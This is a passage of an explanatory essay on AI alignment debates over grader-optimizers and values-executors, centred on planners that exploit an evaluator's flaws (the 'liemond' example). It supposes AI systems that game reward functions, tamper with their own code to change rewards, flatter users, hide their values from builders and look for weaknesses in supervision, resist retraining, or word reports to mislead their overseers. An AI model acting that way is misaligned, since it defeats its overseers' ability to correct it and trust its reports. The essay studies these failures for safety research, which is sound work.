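Shah also discussed grader-optimizers at length with Charles Foster, who had given Turner and Baker feedback on their essay. Shah said that a human grader and an AI actor, taken as a whole, could still be trying to avoid errors in evaluation, as long as the grader gave high marks to plans for improving the evaluation. Foster disagreed because the system "has 2 agents in it": the human, who is trying to avoid errors, and the actor, which by the definition of a grader-optimizer is trying to propose whatever plan will get the highest mark.

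For the actor to help with the human's project, Foster argued, high marks for improvement aren't enough. If $H$ is the set of plans that would make the evaluation more reliable and $T$ is the set of plans that would trick it, the grader needs

$$\max_{h \in H} E(h) > \max_{t \in T} E(t).$$

Shah accepted this condition, but the diamond system shows that it is hard to meet. Suppose the system could send a sample liemond to a jeweler and correct the evaluator accordingly, and the evaluator scores this plan at 12. The liemond plan scores 100, so the system never consults the jeweler. The engineers could raise the score for consulting the jeweler to 101, but with a slightly larger budget the system could obtain 102 liemonds, and it would again choose the liemonds over the jeweler.

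Foster granted that the AI, considered alone, doesn't break the non-adversarial principle. But he objected that when its designers run it, they should expect one program, A, to inspect the code of another, B, for ways to crash it or make it run commands of A's choosing. He preferred a values-executor, an agent that aims at diamonds and uses evaluation only as a means, because it would have one objective and a reason to avoid fooling itself. Shah thought Foster was holding the two designs to different standards.

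Shah also rejected inferring a system's aims from the aims of its parts. He said it is mostly true that a big company is trying to make money, although most of its employees are not trying to make money for it. A whole can therefore have an aim that most of its parts lack, so finding two agents inside a system doesn't show that the system has no aim of its own.

But a company can have an aim and still contain conflict. A reader of *Subsystem Alignment* mentioned middle managers with their own agendas who alter the information they pass on. We can still say that such a company is trying to make money if it responds to losing money, for instance by dismissing the managers or changing how it pays them. The diamond system doesn't respond in a similar way to a heap of liemonds, though its engineers do. So Shah's claim is more plausible for the human and the AI together, the system he was discussing,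 than for the machine alone.

### Selecting for errors and trying to cause them

Foster's program A looks for flaws in program B, but the tree search described earlier only compares numbers and never reads the value network's code. To decide whether the search is an adversary, we need to distinguish selecting for errors from trying to cause them.

A search selects for errors if the plans it chooses are, on average, more overrated than the plans it considers. This doesn't require a goal, since the optimizer's curse has this effect even if the generator produces plans at random. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of picking a basketball team by height. The players will tend to be worse than their height suggests, even though nobody tried to deceive the selectors.

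A generator is trying to cause errors only if its proposals depend on what it expects the evaluator to get wrong. We could test for this by repairing the liemond flaw and giving the generator a description of the repair. A generator that draws plans at random would propose liemonds as often as before. One that learns only from past scores would keep proposing them until low scores came back. One that uses a model of the evaluator could drop liemonds at once and start looking for another flaw. Only this third generator resembles Foster's program A. The causal analysis that finds two agents in actor-critic systems relies on a more formal test of how behavior adapts.

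The evaluator is harder to describe as a party to the conflict. A frozen evaluator, one that no longer learns from its mistakes, can block a plan without wanting to, as a lock can keep out a burglar. In the diamond system, the engineers are the ones who want to stop the generator from exploiting the evaluator's flaws. While they are still correcting the evaluator, we can describe a contest between them and the generator. Once they stop, nobody opposes the generator, though it may go on finding flaws.

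Someone who holds the two-party view could accept all this and say that the engineers need defenses either way. Floodwater has no intent when it flows over the lowest point in a levee, but people still have to build the levee up. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* draws a related comparison between the strain of designing a very intelligent system that won't turn adversarial and the strain that cryptographers face from an intelligent opponent.

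The difference matters more when engineers test their defenses. A levee that survives a high river in testing will probably survive the same river later, because water doesn't respond to the test, but an intelligent adversary might hold back while it is being tested. Demski and Garrabrant warn that manipulation by an agent is harder to detect in advance than other failures of a measure, partly because the agent has a reason to wait until testing is over.

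They also point out that a large enough space of options will contain some that carry out adversarial strategies. A mindless generator could therefore come across a plan to build a second machine that deceives the evaluator. The adversary would be real, but it would be part of the plan, not the planner.

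## The view that the planner is a tool of an agent that cares about results

A generator that has no model of the evaluator's mistakes is hard to describe as an opponent. The critic in the 2023 discussion went further and denied that the planning module is an independent agent, calling it "a thing that the rest of the agent interacts with" to get what the whole agent wants.

On this third view, the agent is the whole system, as it is on the one-agent view, but it values diamonds rather than scores. It uses its evaluator roughly as a driver uses a fuel gauge. The driver wants fuel in the tank, not a high reading for its own sake, and has made a mistake if the needle sticks at full and the car stops. An agent that wants diamonds but produces a hundred liemonds because its evaluator was wrong has made the same kind of mistake, and it will regret the plan once it finds out what they are.

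On the one-agent view, $E$ defines what the agent wants, whereas on the tool view, the score $E(p)$ is the agent's estimate of the plan's true worth, $V(p)$, which both the agent and its engineers care about. Vivek Hebbar, who commented on Turner's essays, pointed out that such an agent can apply its evaluator to its own way of planning. Let $A$ be the plan "search as widely as possible and carry out whatever scores highest on $E$." An agent that knows its evaluator has flaws will expect $A$ to find something like the liemond plan, so it will give $A$ a low score and plan in some other way. Turner liked the suggestion, though he doubts that people have a complete, ideal measure of value behind their everyday judgments.

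### Calling the planner with a goal

The critic's argument depends on the task the agent gives its planner. We can picture the planner as a subroutine, a piece of code that the rest of a program calls, which takes a goal and returns a plan. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) calls this general-purpose search when it works for a wide range of goals. Such a planner can also call itself to solve part of a problem. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, it might first use the same method to find a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento.

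A planner like this has no goal of its own to get high scores from the evaluator. If the agent asks it to "find a route to the bar," it returns a route. If the agent asks it to "find the plan that I would score highest," it searches for flaws in the evaluator and might well find them. But the critic saw no reason for an agent that wants diamonds to make that request when it could ask for diamonds. The agent can also reject a plan, perhaps because the plan is too extreme or conflicts with another goal.

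Now suppose that the agent has never heard of liemonds and that its concept of a diamond is loose enough to include them. The critic granted that the agent would gladly accept a liemond if it came across one. To get diamonds, though, it would study geology, look up the word "diamond" or visit a jewelry store, all of which lead to diamonds. Liemonds come from a different process, so the agent would have to ask different questions to learn how to make them. The critic also expected each real diamond the agent found to make it better at finding others.

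The critic was uneasy with the phrase "planning module" because it suggested a homunculus, a little agent inside the agent. Also, not every trained system contains a planner that accepts new goals. *Searching for Goals*, a study of a small agent in a simple simulated world, found reflexes that could be at least partly redirected to other goals, but it found no long-range planning that could be redirected.

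### Systems that supply different parts of agency

*Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* gives a more general account of how a planner can lack goals of its own. It divides agency into four features: goals, awareness of the situation, planning capacity and the power to act. Someone who wants tea, for example, has a goal, knows where the kettle is, can work out that she should go downstairs and switch it on, and has the hands and legs to do it. A person has all four features, but a person or an organization can also get some of them from elsewhere.

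| Outside system | What it supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning advisor | Planning | A coach |
| Planning oracle | Planning and awareness of the situation | A management consultant |
| Agentic tool | The power to act, with some planning and local knowledge | An employee who builds a website to a client's brief |
| Autonomous agent | Everything except the goals | The executor of a will |

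A company and its board of directors are a more unusual case. The company has the goal of maximizing value for its shareholders, but it isn't conscious and can't plan. The board plans, and the company then takes formal actions such as appointing a chief executive.

In these terms, the diamond generator is a planning advisor. A human advisor may have an ulterior motive, so we might worry that the generator has one too. The essay argues that planning without ulterior motives is possible in principle. For example, people can work out how a burglar would break into their house without wanting to burgle it. But the essay warns that developers may find it hard to build a strong general planner without accidentally giving it aims of its own. A planner can be biased without having such aims, like a friend who never suggests anything illegal.

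The tool view requires a planner with no motives of its own and an agent that gives it the right goal. *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* mentions that engineers could specify a goal by writing it down, or by training a classifier to approve of certain outcomes and making its approval the goal. If the classifier approves of liemonds, even a planner with no ulterior motive will propose them, because they satisfy the goal. The exploit then comes from the goal rather than from the planner's own aims.

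### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner's parable of the two children contrasts wanting something with wanting approval for it. In it, a mother whose son has been goofing off at school can choose what he cares about. He becomes *value-child* if she makes him care about working hard and behaving well, and *evaluation-child* if she makes him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well.

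At first both children do well. But as evaluation-child gets smarter, he learns more about how his mother judges plans. She has a crush on his gym teacher, so she overrates plans that keep him near the teacher. He starts working a little less and spending more time near the teacher. Eventually he understands her judgment well enough to sketch it as a computer program. He finds that if he writes some strange scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, his model of her returns a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. For evaluation-child this is an excellent plan. Value-child has no reason to look for it, because the scribbles wouldn't help him learn anything.

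Some readers doubted that value-child could exist, so Turner described how the child might think on his first day back at school. His friends greet him and start talking about Fortnite. He predicts that this conversation will make him daydream about games in math class, so his immediate goal becomes getting away from them. He asks a boy called Steven about the third homework problem and starts walking away. He has made and carried out a plan that helps him work hard, without searching for the plan he would rate as the most hardworking.

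Value-child can still make terrible mistakes. In one reader's example, he picks up some popular neuroscience, decides that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and dies when a friend tries to perform it. Turner agreed that this could happen. On the tool view, such an exploit is an accident, because value-child would have badly overrated the plan while pursuing something else, without looking for a plan to overrate.

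### Grader-optimizers and values-executors

Evaluation-child is a grader-optimizer, and value-child is a values-executor. Many readers thought Turner was objecting to any agent that scores its plans, and in December 2022 he clarified that using a grader doesn't make an agent a grader-optimizer.

Turner contrasts two people planning their free time. One wants to have fun. The other wants to find the plan that seems the most fun, whether or not any fun comes of it. Suppose that thinking about a certain plan would make either of them wrongly expect a wonderful afternoon. The first person would reject the plan if he understood this, and the second would gladly adopt it.

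Turner applies the distinction in a short quiz about a man called Bill. In one scenario, Bill finds his workshop windows shattered and his diamonds gone, and tries to decide quickly what to do next. In the other, all Bill has ever wanted is to believe that he has diamonds, so he studies neuroscience to find better ways to delude himself. Only the second Bill is a grader-optimizer. Shah called the second Bill's goal perfectly coherent. If he is right, a false belief that he has diamonds would fulfill the second Bill's goal, even though it would be a mistake for the first.

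We can't tell directly from an agent's training which kind of agent it is. If engineers reward a robot each time it touches a diamond, they are grading it, but the robot may come to care about diamonds and not about rewards. Foster suggests asking what the agent's choices depend on. His example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent can learn to head either for a coin or for the right-hand corner. Both habits produce the same behavior until someone moves the coin out of that corner. Likewise, a diamond agent and a grader-optimizer may behave alike until getting diamonds and getting high grades require different plans.

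Turner also theorizes that values are *shards*, influences on decisions that become active in particular situations. A person's liking for candy might consist of thousands of small rules, such as reaching for candy when they see it, or making a detour for it when they are hungry and low on sugar. If they lost one of the rules, they would still like candy. The rules guide the person's planning but don't necessarily add up to a score, so Turner thinks that "maximizing" a liking for candy makes no literal sense. He concludes that values can be imperfect without being exploitable in the way an imperfect grader is.

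Shah replied that he was worried about wrong rules, not missing ones. If the agent produces a picture of diamonds during training and the engineers reward it because they think the diamonds are real, it may learn to value pictures. If they reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, it may later fill the universe with clear quartz. Such an agent would be a values-executor, but by its own standard it wouldn't have made a mistake. The tool view therefore applies only if the agent already values diamonds.

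### The dispute over the pseudocode

To make value-child's thinking more concrete, Turner wrote some pseudocode, an informal sketch of a computer program. The program begins with a plan to do nothing and improves it as follows:

1. A generative model, which has learned what plans tend to look like, suggests five changes to the plan.
2. A world model predicts the consequences of each change.
3. A function called `diamondShard` rates those consequences by the number of diamonds.
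4. The program adopts the first change that raises the rating, then returns to step 1.

When it finds no further improvement, the program carries out the plan.

Shah was surprised, because the program looked to him like an ordinary planner and therefore like a grader-optimizer. The only point of suggesting changes seemed to be to get higher outputs from `diamondShard`. He asked Turner what would have to change to make the program a grader-optimizer.

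Turner's first answer was to replace `diamondShard` with `diamondShardShard`, a function based on the output of the part that evaluates diamonds. Shah then wrote out both functions. Each looks up one fact about a plan's predicted consequences. `diamondShard` looks up the number of diamonds, and `diamondShardShard` looks up the output of a diamond grader.

Suppose that the world model can tell diamonds from liemonds but the grader can't. The three plans from the diamond example would then receive these ratings:

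| Plan | What it would produce | `diamondShard` | `diamondShardShard` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 diamonds | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 diamonds | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 100 liemonds, no diamonds | 0 | 100 |

A program that uses `diamondShard` picks plan 2, and one that uses `diamondShardShard` picks plan 3. Turner wanted this difference, but it depends on the world model being better than the grader. If the world model also misclassifies liemonds as diamonds, `diamondShard` rates plan 3 at 100 and both programs make liemonds.

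Shah objected that both programs choose plans by the output of a predictive model. `diamondShard` uses the world model alone, while `diamondShardShard` uses the world model combined with the grader. The rest of the planner is the same and searches just as hard for high ratings. If the grader were good at detecting plans that would trick it, and gave them low ratings, `diamondShardShard` might work. So Shah thought the argument against it depended on a prediction that the grader would be bad at this.

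Turner answered partly with an analogy to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. Each step adjusts the network to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors, but the method isn't equivalent to searching all possible networks for one with the lowest loss. Similarly, a program that accepts small improvements to a plan isn't searching all possible plans for the highest-rated one. Shah still thought the comparison with a full search was a decent first approximation.

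Turner also corrected his first answer. He said that changing the rating function isn't enough, because the generative model would be different as well. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman rate plans differently, but they also think of different plans, since each has spent years learning about what he cares about. Similarly, a program whose training rewarded high outputs from the grader would have learned a lot about the grader and might suggest studying the grader's code, while one whose training rewarded diamonds would tend to suggest ways of getting diamonds. Turner concluded that engineers can't use just any model as an agent's generator or evaluator.

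This is a good reason to expect fewer exploits from the first program, but how many fewer depends on the search. In the earlier tree search example, an action network that strongly favored mining only delayed the discovery of liemonds. Turner's program stops when it can't find an improvement, so it may never find an exploit.

Shah accepted that the generative models would differ. But he said that if a design is safe because of what its training rewarded, anyone arguing for it has to explain how that training would go. Turner had mostly compared finished agents. Turner suggested that they had resolved much of their disagreement, but Shah said they hadn't. Shah still lacked a definition that excluded Turner's program but included the designs Turner opposed, such as agents that choose whatever actions they expect a person to approve. Turner had already admitted that he was somewhat confused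 about where to draw the line, and he had relied on examples to convey it. The examples of the two Bills are clear, but they don't settle how to classify a program that uses its estimate of diamonds to choose every step.

### Whether a capable planner would find the flaws anyway

The commenter in the 2023 discussion expected a capable planner to discover liemonds even if its training had involved only diamonds. Nikola Tesla invented the three-phase motor without having seen one, and a smart agent should likewise be able to think of liemonds. Because liemonds are so easy to make, they would also be an obvious way to raise the score. Calling the planner with narrow goals does not necessarily help, because some part of the agent has to choose those goals and could choose "make liemonds."

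The commenter imagined an agent deciding whether to simulate a possibly hostile superintelligence, research diamonds or research liemonds. The agent rules out the simulation because it knows the superintelligence might trick it. But if the agent values liemonds as much as diamonds, liemond research doesn't look like a trick, and the agent chooses it because liemonds are cheaper. Thinking about its own thinking protects the agent from being deceived but doesn't change what it values.

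The critic agreed that the agent could think of liemonds but denied that it would want to make them. The critic and the commenter were partly describing different agents. The commenter's agent had learned to value both diamonds and liemonds, while the critic's had learned to value diamonds, though its concept of them might fail in unusual cases. The critic's agent would regard liemonds as fakes if it understood what they were. The critic conceded that if it could never understand this, someone could fool it into making them.

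Even an agent that wants only diamonds may come across an exploit by chance. The critic compared this to taking 10,000 images from a model trained to produce faces and keeping the five that a face classifier rates highest. The critic bet that all five would be faces, because the model hardly ever produces the meaningless patterns to which the classifier would give absurdly high scores.

The commenter answered by measuring the amount of selection. Choosing the best of $N$ samples applies $\log_2 N$ bits of selection, or about 13 bits for 10,000 images. If it takes $n$ bits of selection to find an image that fools the classifier, a search that stays somewhat below $n$ bits is fairly safe. For example, if one image in 100,000 fools the classifier, $n$ is about 17, and a sample of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of containing such an image. A well-trained generator can make such images rarer, but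 as with the rare liemond plans, a wide enough search will still find them unless the generator can't produce them.

Shah gave the example of an AI that values diamonds and runs a huge number of factories. The AI thinks of a way to save energy that would leave some impurities in the stones. Even a 0.001% saving would be worth a lot at that scale, but the AI isn't sure how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond, so it has to think carefully about its concept of a diamond before deciding. Shah said we could describe this as a search for errors in that concept, which the AI has to defend against its own plans for efficiency. He asked how that differs from a planner that exploits a grader.

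Foster answered that the same motive guides both the search for savings and the caution about them. The AI wants diamonds, so it has a reason to notice that a looser standard today might lead it, step by step, to fill the universe with things it doesn't now consider diamonds. It might accept stones of 99.9% purity only after finding a way to commit itself to never lowering the threshold further. It could still get this wrong, but no part of it would gain from the error, whereas a grader-optimizer gains when its grader overrates a plan.

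Foster also thought that engineers would have less to get right with a values-executor, because they would only have to make it care about diamonds. With a grader-optimizer, they would have to make it care about the grader's output and also build a grader it couldn't exploit. Shah replied that engineers can't reliably teach a value unless they can tell which plans deserve a reward. If they misjudge, they may get something like his "almost-value-child," who values challenges that require hard work, and so takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. If they can judge plans reliably, Shah argued, they already have most of what they need for a robust grader.

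Foster suggested that engineers might instead learn to read the agent's reasoning and reward it for having the right reasons, even when its plans were too complicated to check. Shah accepted this as a way of evaluating plans. They eventually agreed that neither design was obviously better, though Foster still considered values-executors more promising. Shah leaned toward grader-optimizers for cases where people don't yet know what they want, because a grader can give higher scores to plans that help them work it out.

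### Ideas that mislead the people who have them

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on decision theory and AI alignment, based his objection on human experience. Turner says he seldom considers more than three plans at a time and avoids lines of thought that would probably mislead him. Wei Dai replied that people who think this way still fall for scams, join cults and invent crazy ideologies. These people are Turner's main example of agents that care about results, yet they often adopt ideas they badly overrate.

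Turner pointed out that most of these cases involve someone else working to persuade the victim. Wei Dai thought that many strange religions and philosophies came from people honestly trying to answer hard questions for themselves. Turner conceded that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had assumed. But he maintained that his main argument concerned agents that seek out such ideas, and that an agent that only stumbles on them is in much less danger.

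Turner had also described how a mind can mislead itself without an outside persuader. Someone who wants a laptop made of gold may tell himself that buying it will stimulate the economy and so help other people. His desire for luxury has shaped the plan to appeal to his concern for others. Turner calls this motivated reasoning and expects it to disappear in agents smart enough to settle conflicts among their values. Until then, one of an agent's values may shape a plan so that another doesn't rule it out, which is close to the conflict that the tool view was meant to avoid.

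Wei Dai's larger worry was about scale. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search through as many ideas as the society does. As an invented example, suppose that one idea in 100,000 is dangerous, meaning that it would deceive anyone who seriously considered it, and that a person seriously considers 1,000 ideas in a lifetime. Each person then has about a 1% chance of meeting a dangerous idea. In a population of a million, about 10,000 people would be deceived, and the others might be able to stop them. A single AI that considered all one billion ideas would expect to meet 10,000 dangerous ones. To reduce its overall risk to one person's 1%, it would have to make dangerous ideas a million times rarer among those it considers. An agent can therefore sincerely want to avoid fooling itself and still do so repeatedly.

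Wei Dai hoped people could learn enough about correct reasoning to tell which thoughts are dangerous before having them. He also compared an AI's evaluator to charitable funders, who read many proposals written to win them over. Nobody thinks this makes funding hopeless, and funders try to become harder to fool. Turner agreed that funders should do this, since the world already contains people who want their money. But he said that someone designing a system from scratch would be unwise to fill it with applicants who care only about the funders' opinion.

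People who have left a cult often say that joining was a mistake. On the tool view, they may say this because they wanted truth or companionship and their judgment about where to find it was wrong. But while they were members, many would have denied that joining was a mistake, and an observer who asked them then might have concluded that they had what they valued.

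## The view that the builders belong inside the boundary

On the tool view, no part of an agent that wants diamonds gains from overrating a plan. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI systems safe, told Turner that this claim depends on leaving the programmer out of the analysis.

Suppose a programmer wants an AI to pursue diamonds, as the programmer understands the word. In the design Turner prefers, the AI comes to value diamonds as it understands them, while in the design he opposes, it pursues diamonds as an evaluator understands them. Either understanding can differ from the programmer's. If it does, the programmer will see an AI that has found a loophole, though the AI in Turner's preferred design will see only a clever new way to make diamonds.

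Write $V(p)$, as before, for what plan $p$ is worth to the programmer, $E(p)$ for the evaluator's score, and $U(p)$ for the worth of the plan's results by the AI's own idea of a diamond. The two designs can go wrong through the gaps

$$U(p) - V(p) \quad \text{and} \quad E(p) - V(p).$$

If we leave out the programmer, $V$ disappears from both designs. The first contains only an AI and its own values, which have nothing to conflict with. The second still contains a planner and an evaluator, which still seem to be in conflict. Byrnes thought this explained why the first design seemed free of conflict, and wrote, "But the conflict is still there! It's just off-stage."

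He made the same reply to Turner's claim that a thoughtful agent will avoid adversarial inputs to its own values. The AI decides which inputs count as adversarial, so its caution protects its own idea of a diamond. If that idea includes clear quartz, the AI has no reason to suspect a plan to make quartz.

Byrnes suspected that Turner really objected to crude evaluators, which never learn, can't detect sketchy plans and face an enormous search. Turner had argued that a liking for candy survives the loss of a few small rules. Byrnes answered that an evaluator could be just as resilient. For example, one that compared each plan with a billion graded patterns and took a weighted average would work about as well after losing a few of them.

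After more discussion with Byrnes, Turner attributed their apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing and clarified what he meant by a grader-optimizer. Byrnes later distinguished two claims that readers might find in Turner's essays. The first is that people carry out the plans that feel like good ideas to them, which is close to a tautology. The second is that people think about how to have that feeling and do whatever will produce it, which is true only of hedonists. Turner was warning against designs of the second kind, and he found nothing to disagree with in Byrnes's account.

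This clarified which agents Turner was criticizing, but the off-stage argument still holds, because an AI that values quartz isn't a hedonist and its programmer doesn't get any diamonds.

### Shah's rewritten stories

Rohin Shah made a similar argument in an exchange with Charles Foster. Foster had said that a grader-optimizer works against itself, and that on reflection it should abandon this way of thinking in its own interest. Shah replied that an AI that cares only about its evaluator's output can't regard the evaluator as mistaken, because it has no other standard to judge by. His example was AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes an external reward signal. AIXI would not do better by its own standard if it stopped maximizing that signal. Foster conceded that he had claimed too much.

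Foster could still say that the human and the AI together work at cross purposes. But Shah thought Foster included the human when analyzing grader-optimizers and left the human out when analyzing values-executors. To show this, Shah paired each complaint about grader-optimizers with a matching story about values-executors. He wrote both the complaint and the story in the last pair.

| Complaint about a grader-optimizer | Shah's version for a values-executor |
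|---|---|
| The AI looks for plans that the evaluator overrates, while the evaluator tries not to be fooled. | The AI looks for plans that its values overrate by human standards, while people work to make those values more accurate. |
| One program inspects another for ways to crash it or take it over. | The AI inspects people for ways to deceive them or seize their resources. |
| The AI alters its own brain so that it seems to have lots of diamonds. | The AI learned in training to value the sight of diamonds, and alters its own brain to see them. |

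Shah also turned Foster's defense of values-executors into a defense of grader-optimizers. Foster had said that a values-executor doesn't care about the gap between its values and human ones. It is no more drawn to plans that people would hate than to plans they would love, and it has no reason to widen the gap. Shah replaced the AI's values with the evaluator's scores, and human values with real diamonds. In his version, a grader-optimizer doesn't care about the gap between scores and diamonds either, and has no reason to make its evaluator less accurate. He asked Foster which part of this was false.

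Shah then issued a challenge to describe a failure of a grader-optimizer that had no counterpart for a values-executor. The story had to end with something bad happening in the world, so an AI that merely "cared" about the wrong thing wouldn't count.

### One problem or two

Foster argued that a grader-optimizer has an incentive to manipulate its evaluator even when everything goes according to plan. Shah objected that in that case the evaluator is perfect and nobody can manipulate it. But Foster had a different plan in mind, which required only that the engineers choose an evaluator and succeed in making the AI aim for high scores from it.

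That is why he counted two problems for a grader-optimizer (the AI's aim and an evaluator it can't exploit) and only one for a values-executor (the aim). He tried to keep the comparison fair by assuming that each AI has a correct concept of what it is aiming at. Even with that assumption, someone could still trick the values-executor into making cubic zirconia, a common imitation diamond. But the AI would be trying to avoid such tricks, so the engineers could let it do much of the work of getting better at detecting them.

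Another commenter expressed the count as a sum. If $d_1$ is the difficulty of giving an AI the right aim and $d_2$ is the difficulty of building a safe evaluator, the total difficulty is $d_1$ for a values-executor and $d_1 + d_2$ for a grader-optimizer. Shah answered that the comparison depends on the sizes of the two terms, and that $d_2$ may be close to zero for engineers who have already overcome $d_1$.

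His reason was that both difficulties come from a deeper one, which is judging the AI's plans accurately. Let $X$ mean that the engineers can give an AI the aim they intend, $Y$ that they have an evaluator the AI can't exploit, and $Z$ that they can judge its plans accurately. Teaching a value takes accurate judgments, and accurate judgments already supply a reliable evaluator, so

$$X \Rightarrow Z \Rightarrow Y,$$

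and Foster's second problem adds nothing to the first.

Shah called this argument very loose and said it might fail because teaching a value might take only an 80% solution to $Z$, while a safe evaluator might need one of 99% or more. The gap is serious because training and search use judgments differently. Suppose the engineers judge 99 plans out of 100 correctly. If their mistakes are scattered, the AI may still learn what they meant from the other 99. But a planner that searches 1,000 plans against the same judgment will encounter about ten mistakes, and a large enough error can give one of those plans the highest score. Shah's argument is stronger if the mistakes follow a pattern. If the engineers consistently mistake pictures of diamonds for diamonds, even a 1% error rate might teach the AI to value pictures.

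Shah also discussed with Turner two other reasons to think that values-executors are easier. The first is that an evaluator given only a finished plan, such as an instruction to make a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond, may lack the information to tell what the DNA is for. A values-executor rates its own plans, so it probably has that information. Shah replied that engineers could give the evaluator all the reasoning behind a plan, and even the AI's entire training history. He added that engineers face the same problem when they train a values-executor, since they may reward plans whose purpose they don't understand.

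The second reason is that a values-executor needs accurate rewards only during training, whereas an evaluator has to withstand every plan the AI ever proposes, including those it thinks of after it has become much smarter. Shah doubted that a values-executor could safely become smarter without similar care. He expected that if people could edit their own brains, several would destroy themselves. A careful values-executor would think ahead about such changes, but a good evaluator could too. For example, it could reject any plan that made the AI much smarter without improving the evaluator to match.

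Turner gave his own version of the count in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, where he argues that engineers don't need an evaluator that withstands every plan and shouldn't try to build one. He thinks it is easy to describe plausible ways to train an AI without one. Such an evaluator also gives the AI a reason to look for plans the evaluator overrates, so on his account the engineers partly create the second problem themselves.

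Foster came to agree that solving a deeper problem, which he described as understanding the reasons behind an AI's decisions, could make either design safe. He still preferred values-executors. Even with that understanding, he thought, a grader-optimizer would be an agent that wanted high scores and a restraint that stopped it from cheating. The operators would have to keep the restraint working, and the agent would have no wish to help them. He didn't see why engineers who understood the AI that well wouldn't just give it the right aim. Shah answered that people often don't know what the right aim is.

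### Departing from what the builders meant

Shah's rewritten stories show that both designs can end badly for the builders, but it is less clear whether they do so in the same way. A plan departs from what the builders meant if the AI rates it highly and $V$ rates it poorly. We can check this without knowing how the AI found the plan. We can say that the AI searched for the plan *as an error* only if we also know that the error affected the search.

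Turner published a conversation about this difference. The other person suggested that an AI acting on its own values is, from a human's perspective, searching for ways its values differ from human ones. Turner asked whether a child who likes mocha is searching for ways to differ from a parent who likes latte. The child presumably orders mocha for its taste, and would keep ordering it if the parent came to like it too. Similarly, an AI that values quartz would make quartz even if its builders came to value it too.

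The comparison with coffee fails once the builders can switch the AI off. The AI then has a reason to find out how its values differ from theirs, so that it can hide the difference and look for weaknesses in their supervision. Turner allowed that some cases are like this, such as an AI that values paperclips and makes plans that are systematically bad for people, who value love. But he attributed this to the AI's reasons for taking power away from people, not to the optimizer's curse. On his account, the off-stage conflict can be real even though the AI isn't looking for errors in its own values.

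But the coffee test doesn't distinguish the two designs. The diamond system would keep making liemonds even if its engineers came to like them, because its search never uses $V$. Shah was right that neither AI needs to care about the gap between its target and what the builders meant.

The designs differ in how they handle evaluator mistakes that the AI can recognize. Foster showed this by separating the evaluator's forecasts from its ratings. Suppose the evaluator wrongly forecasts 200 diamonds from a mine that the AI knows is empty. A grader-optimizer will propose digging there anyway, because the plan gets a high score. It would even have a reason to study how the evaluator makes its forecasts, to find more such mistakes. An AI that cares about the rating of the actual outcome won't dig there, even if its idea of a diamond is loose enough to include liemonds.

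The empty mine seems to answer Shah's challenge, since the digging wastes money. Shah could reply that engineers who believed in the mine might have rewarded digging during training, which would have taught a values-executor to like plans that merely look productive. That AI would also fail, but only because the engineers had not given it the aim they intended, whereas the grader-optimizer fails even with the intended aim. Foster's asymmetry therefore holds if we assume that training succeeded, and Shah's symmetry is more plausible if we don't.

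Values-executors have their own weakness. If engineers teach an AI to value diamonds and later realize they would have preferred sapphires, the AI has a reason to resist the change, because it would make fewer diamonds if it wanted sapphires. Engineers can redirect a grader-optimizer as long as they can still correct its evaluator. Foster granted that this was useful, but he denied that engineers have to define a goal precisely to teach it. People can train an AI to do a backflip by judging its attempts, without defining "backflip."

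*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report by Shah, Turner and others, also distinguishes two ways an AI can depart from its designers' intentions. *Specification gaming* happens when the AI exploits a flaw in the designers' specification. *Goal misgeneralization* happens when the AI learns an unintended goal that fits its training but leads to bad results in new situations. The two can combine. The report describes AI systems that learned minor forms of gaming in training, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, and occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their rewards.

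In 2022, Byrnes called the failures of Turner's two designs "really the same problem." He drew a related distinction in August 2025 in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, which considers an AI whose desires keep changing in response to a reward function, the rule that assigns rewards. If the changes continue long enough, the AI's desires fit the reward function closely, and it exploits the function's flaws. If they stop early, the AI keeps whatever desires it has and may apply them strangely to new situations. Byrnes describes the choice as "pick your poison" because measures that reduce the first danger can increase the second.

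### Training inside the boundary

Including the builders also raises the question of whether to include the training process they use to shape the AI. Byrnes wrote in an earlier essay, *Reward Is Not Enough*, that the line between an AI and the other algorithms that act on it is arbitrary. He argued in a comment on the essay that if we include training updates and human feedback, the system is bound to contain parts with different goals.

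Suppose engineers reward an AI only for diamonds, but the AI values quartz. If we draw the boundary around the AI as it runs, everything inside serves the pursuit of quartz, but if we include the training updates, part of the system is weakening the desire for quartz. The AI might resist by avoiding situations where it would be rewarded for diamonds. Byrnes compares this to his own decision never to smoke, which protects him from acquiring a desire for cigarettes. Whether the builders should welcome such resistance depends on whether the AI's present desires are good.

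Continued training can also remove the conflict between the AI and its training process by bringing the AI's desires closer to the reward function. If the reward function counts liemonds as diamonds, the AI will eventually want liemonds, but its conflict with the builders will be as large as ever.

Parts with different goals don't always work against each other. Byrnes gives the example of a young songbird. One area of its brain controls the notes and gets more reward the better the song sounds. Another decides whether to practice and gets more reward for practicing the worse the song sounds. Together, these opposing reward signals teach the bird to sing. Byrnes also says he would be happy to own a copy of AlphaZero, even though the chess-playing program doesn't share his goal of world peace. He would want it to share his goals only if it were a powerful agent that could pursue goals of any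 kind.

A reader worried that evolution can use this trick more safely than engineers can, because it can adjust the balance over millions of birds in a stable environment. The balance can fail if the environment changes. Byrnes accepted the danger but thought engineers would have to deal with conflicting parts anyway. Some people, for example, freeze their credit cards in ice to stop themselves from spending.

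Byrnes would even give the parts of a system different goals on purpose. For example, an AI might be designing a solar panel and reporting on its progress. If one reward signal trains the whole system, the AI may learn to choose its words to protect the project, and mislead the people it reports to. Byrnes would train the part that chooses the words separately, and reward it only for clear and honest communication. He also thought strong barriers between the two parts would probably be better, so that the planner would need a complicated hacking project just to learn how the other part worked.

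## What theories of the divided mind say about parts that act

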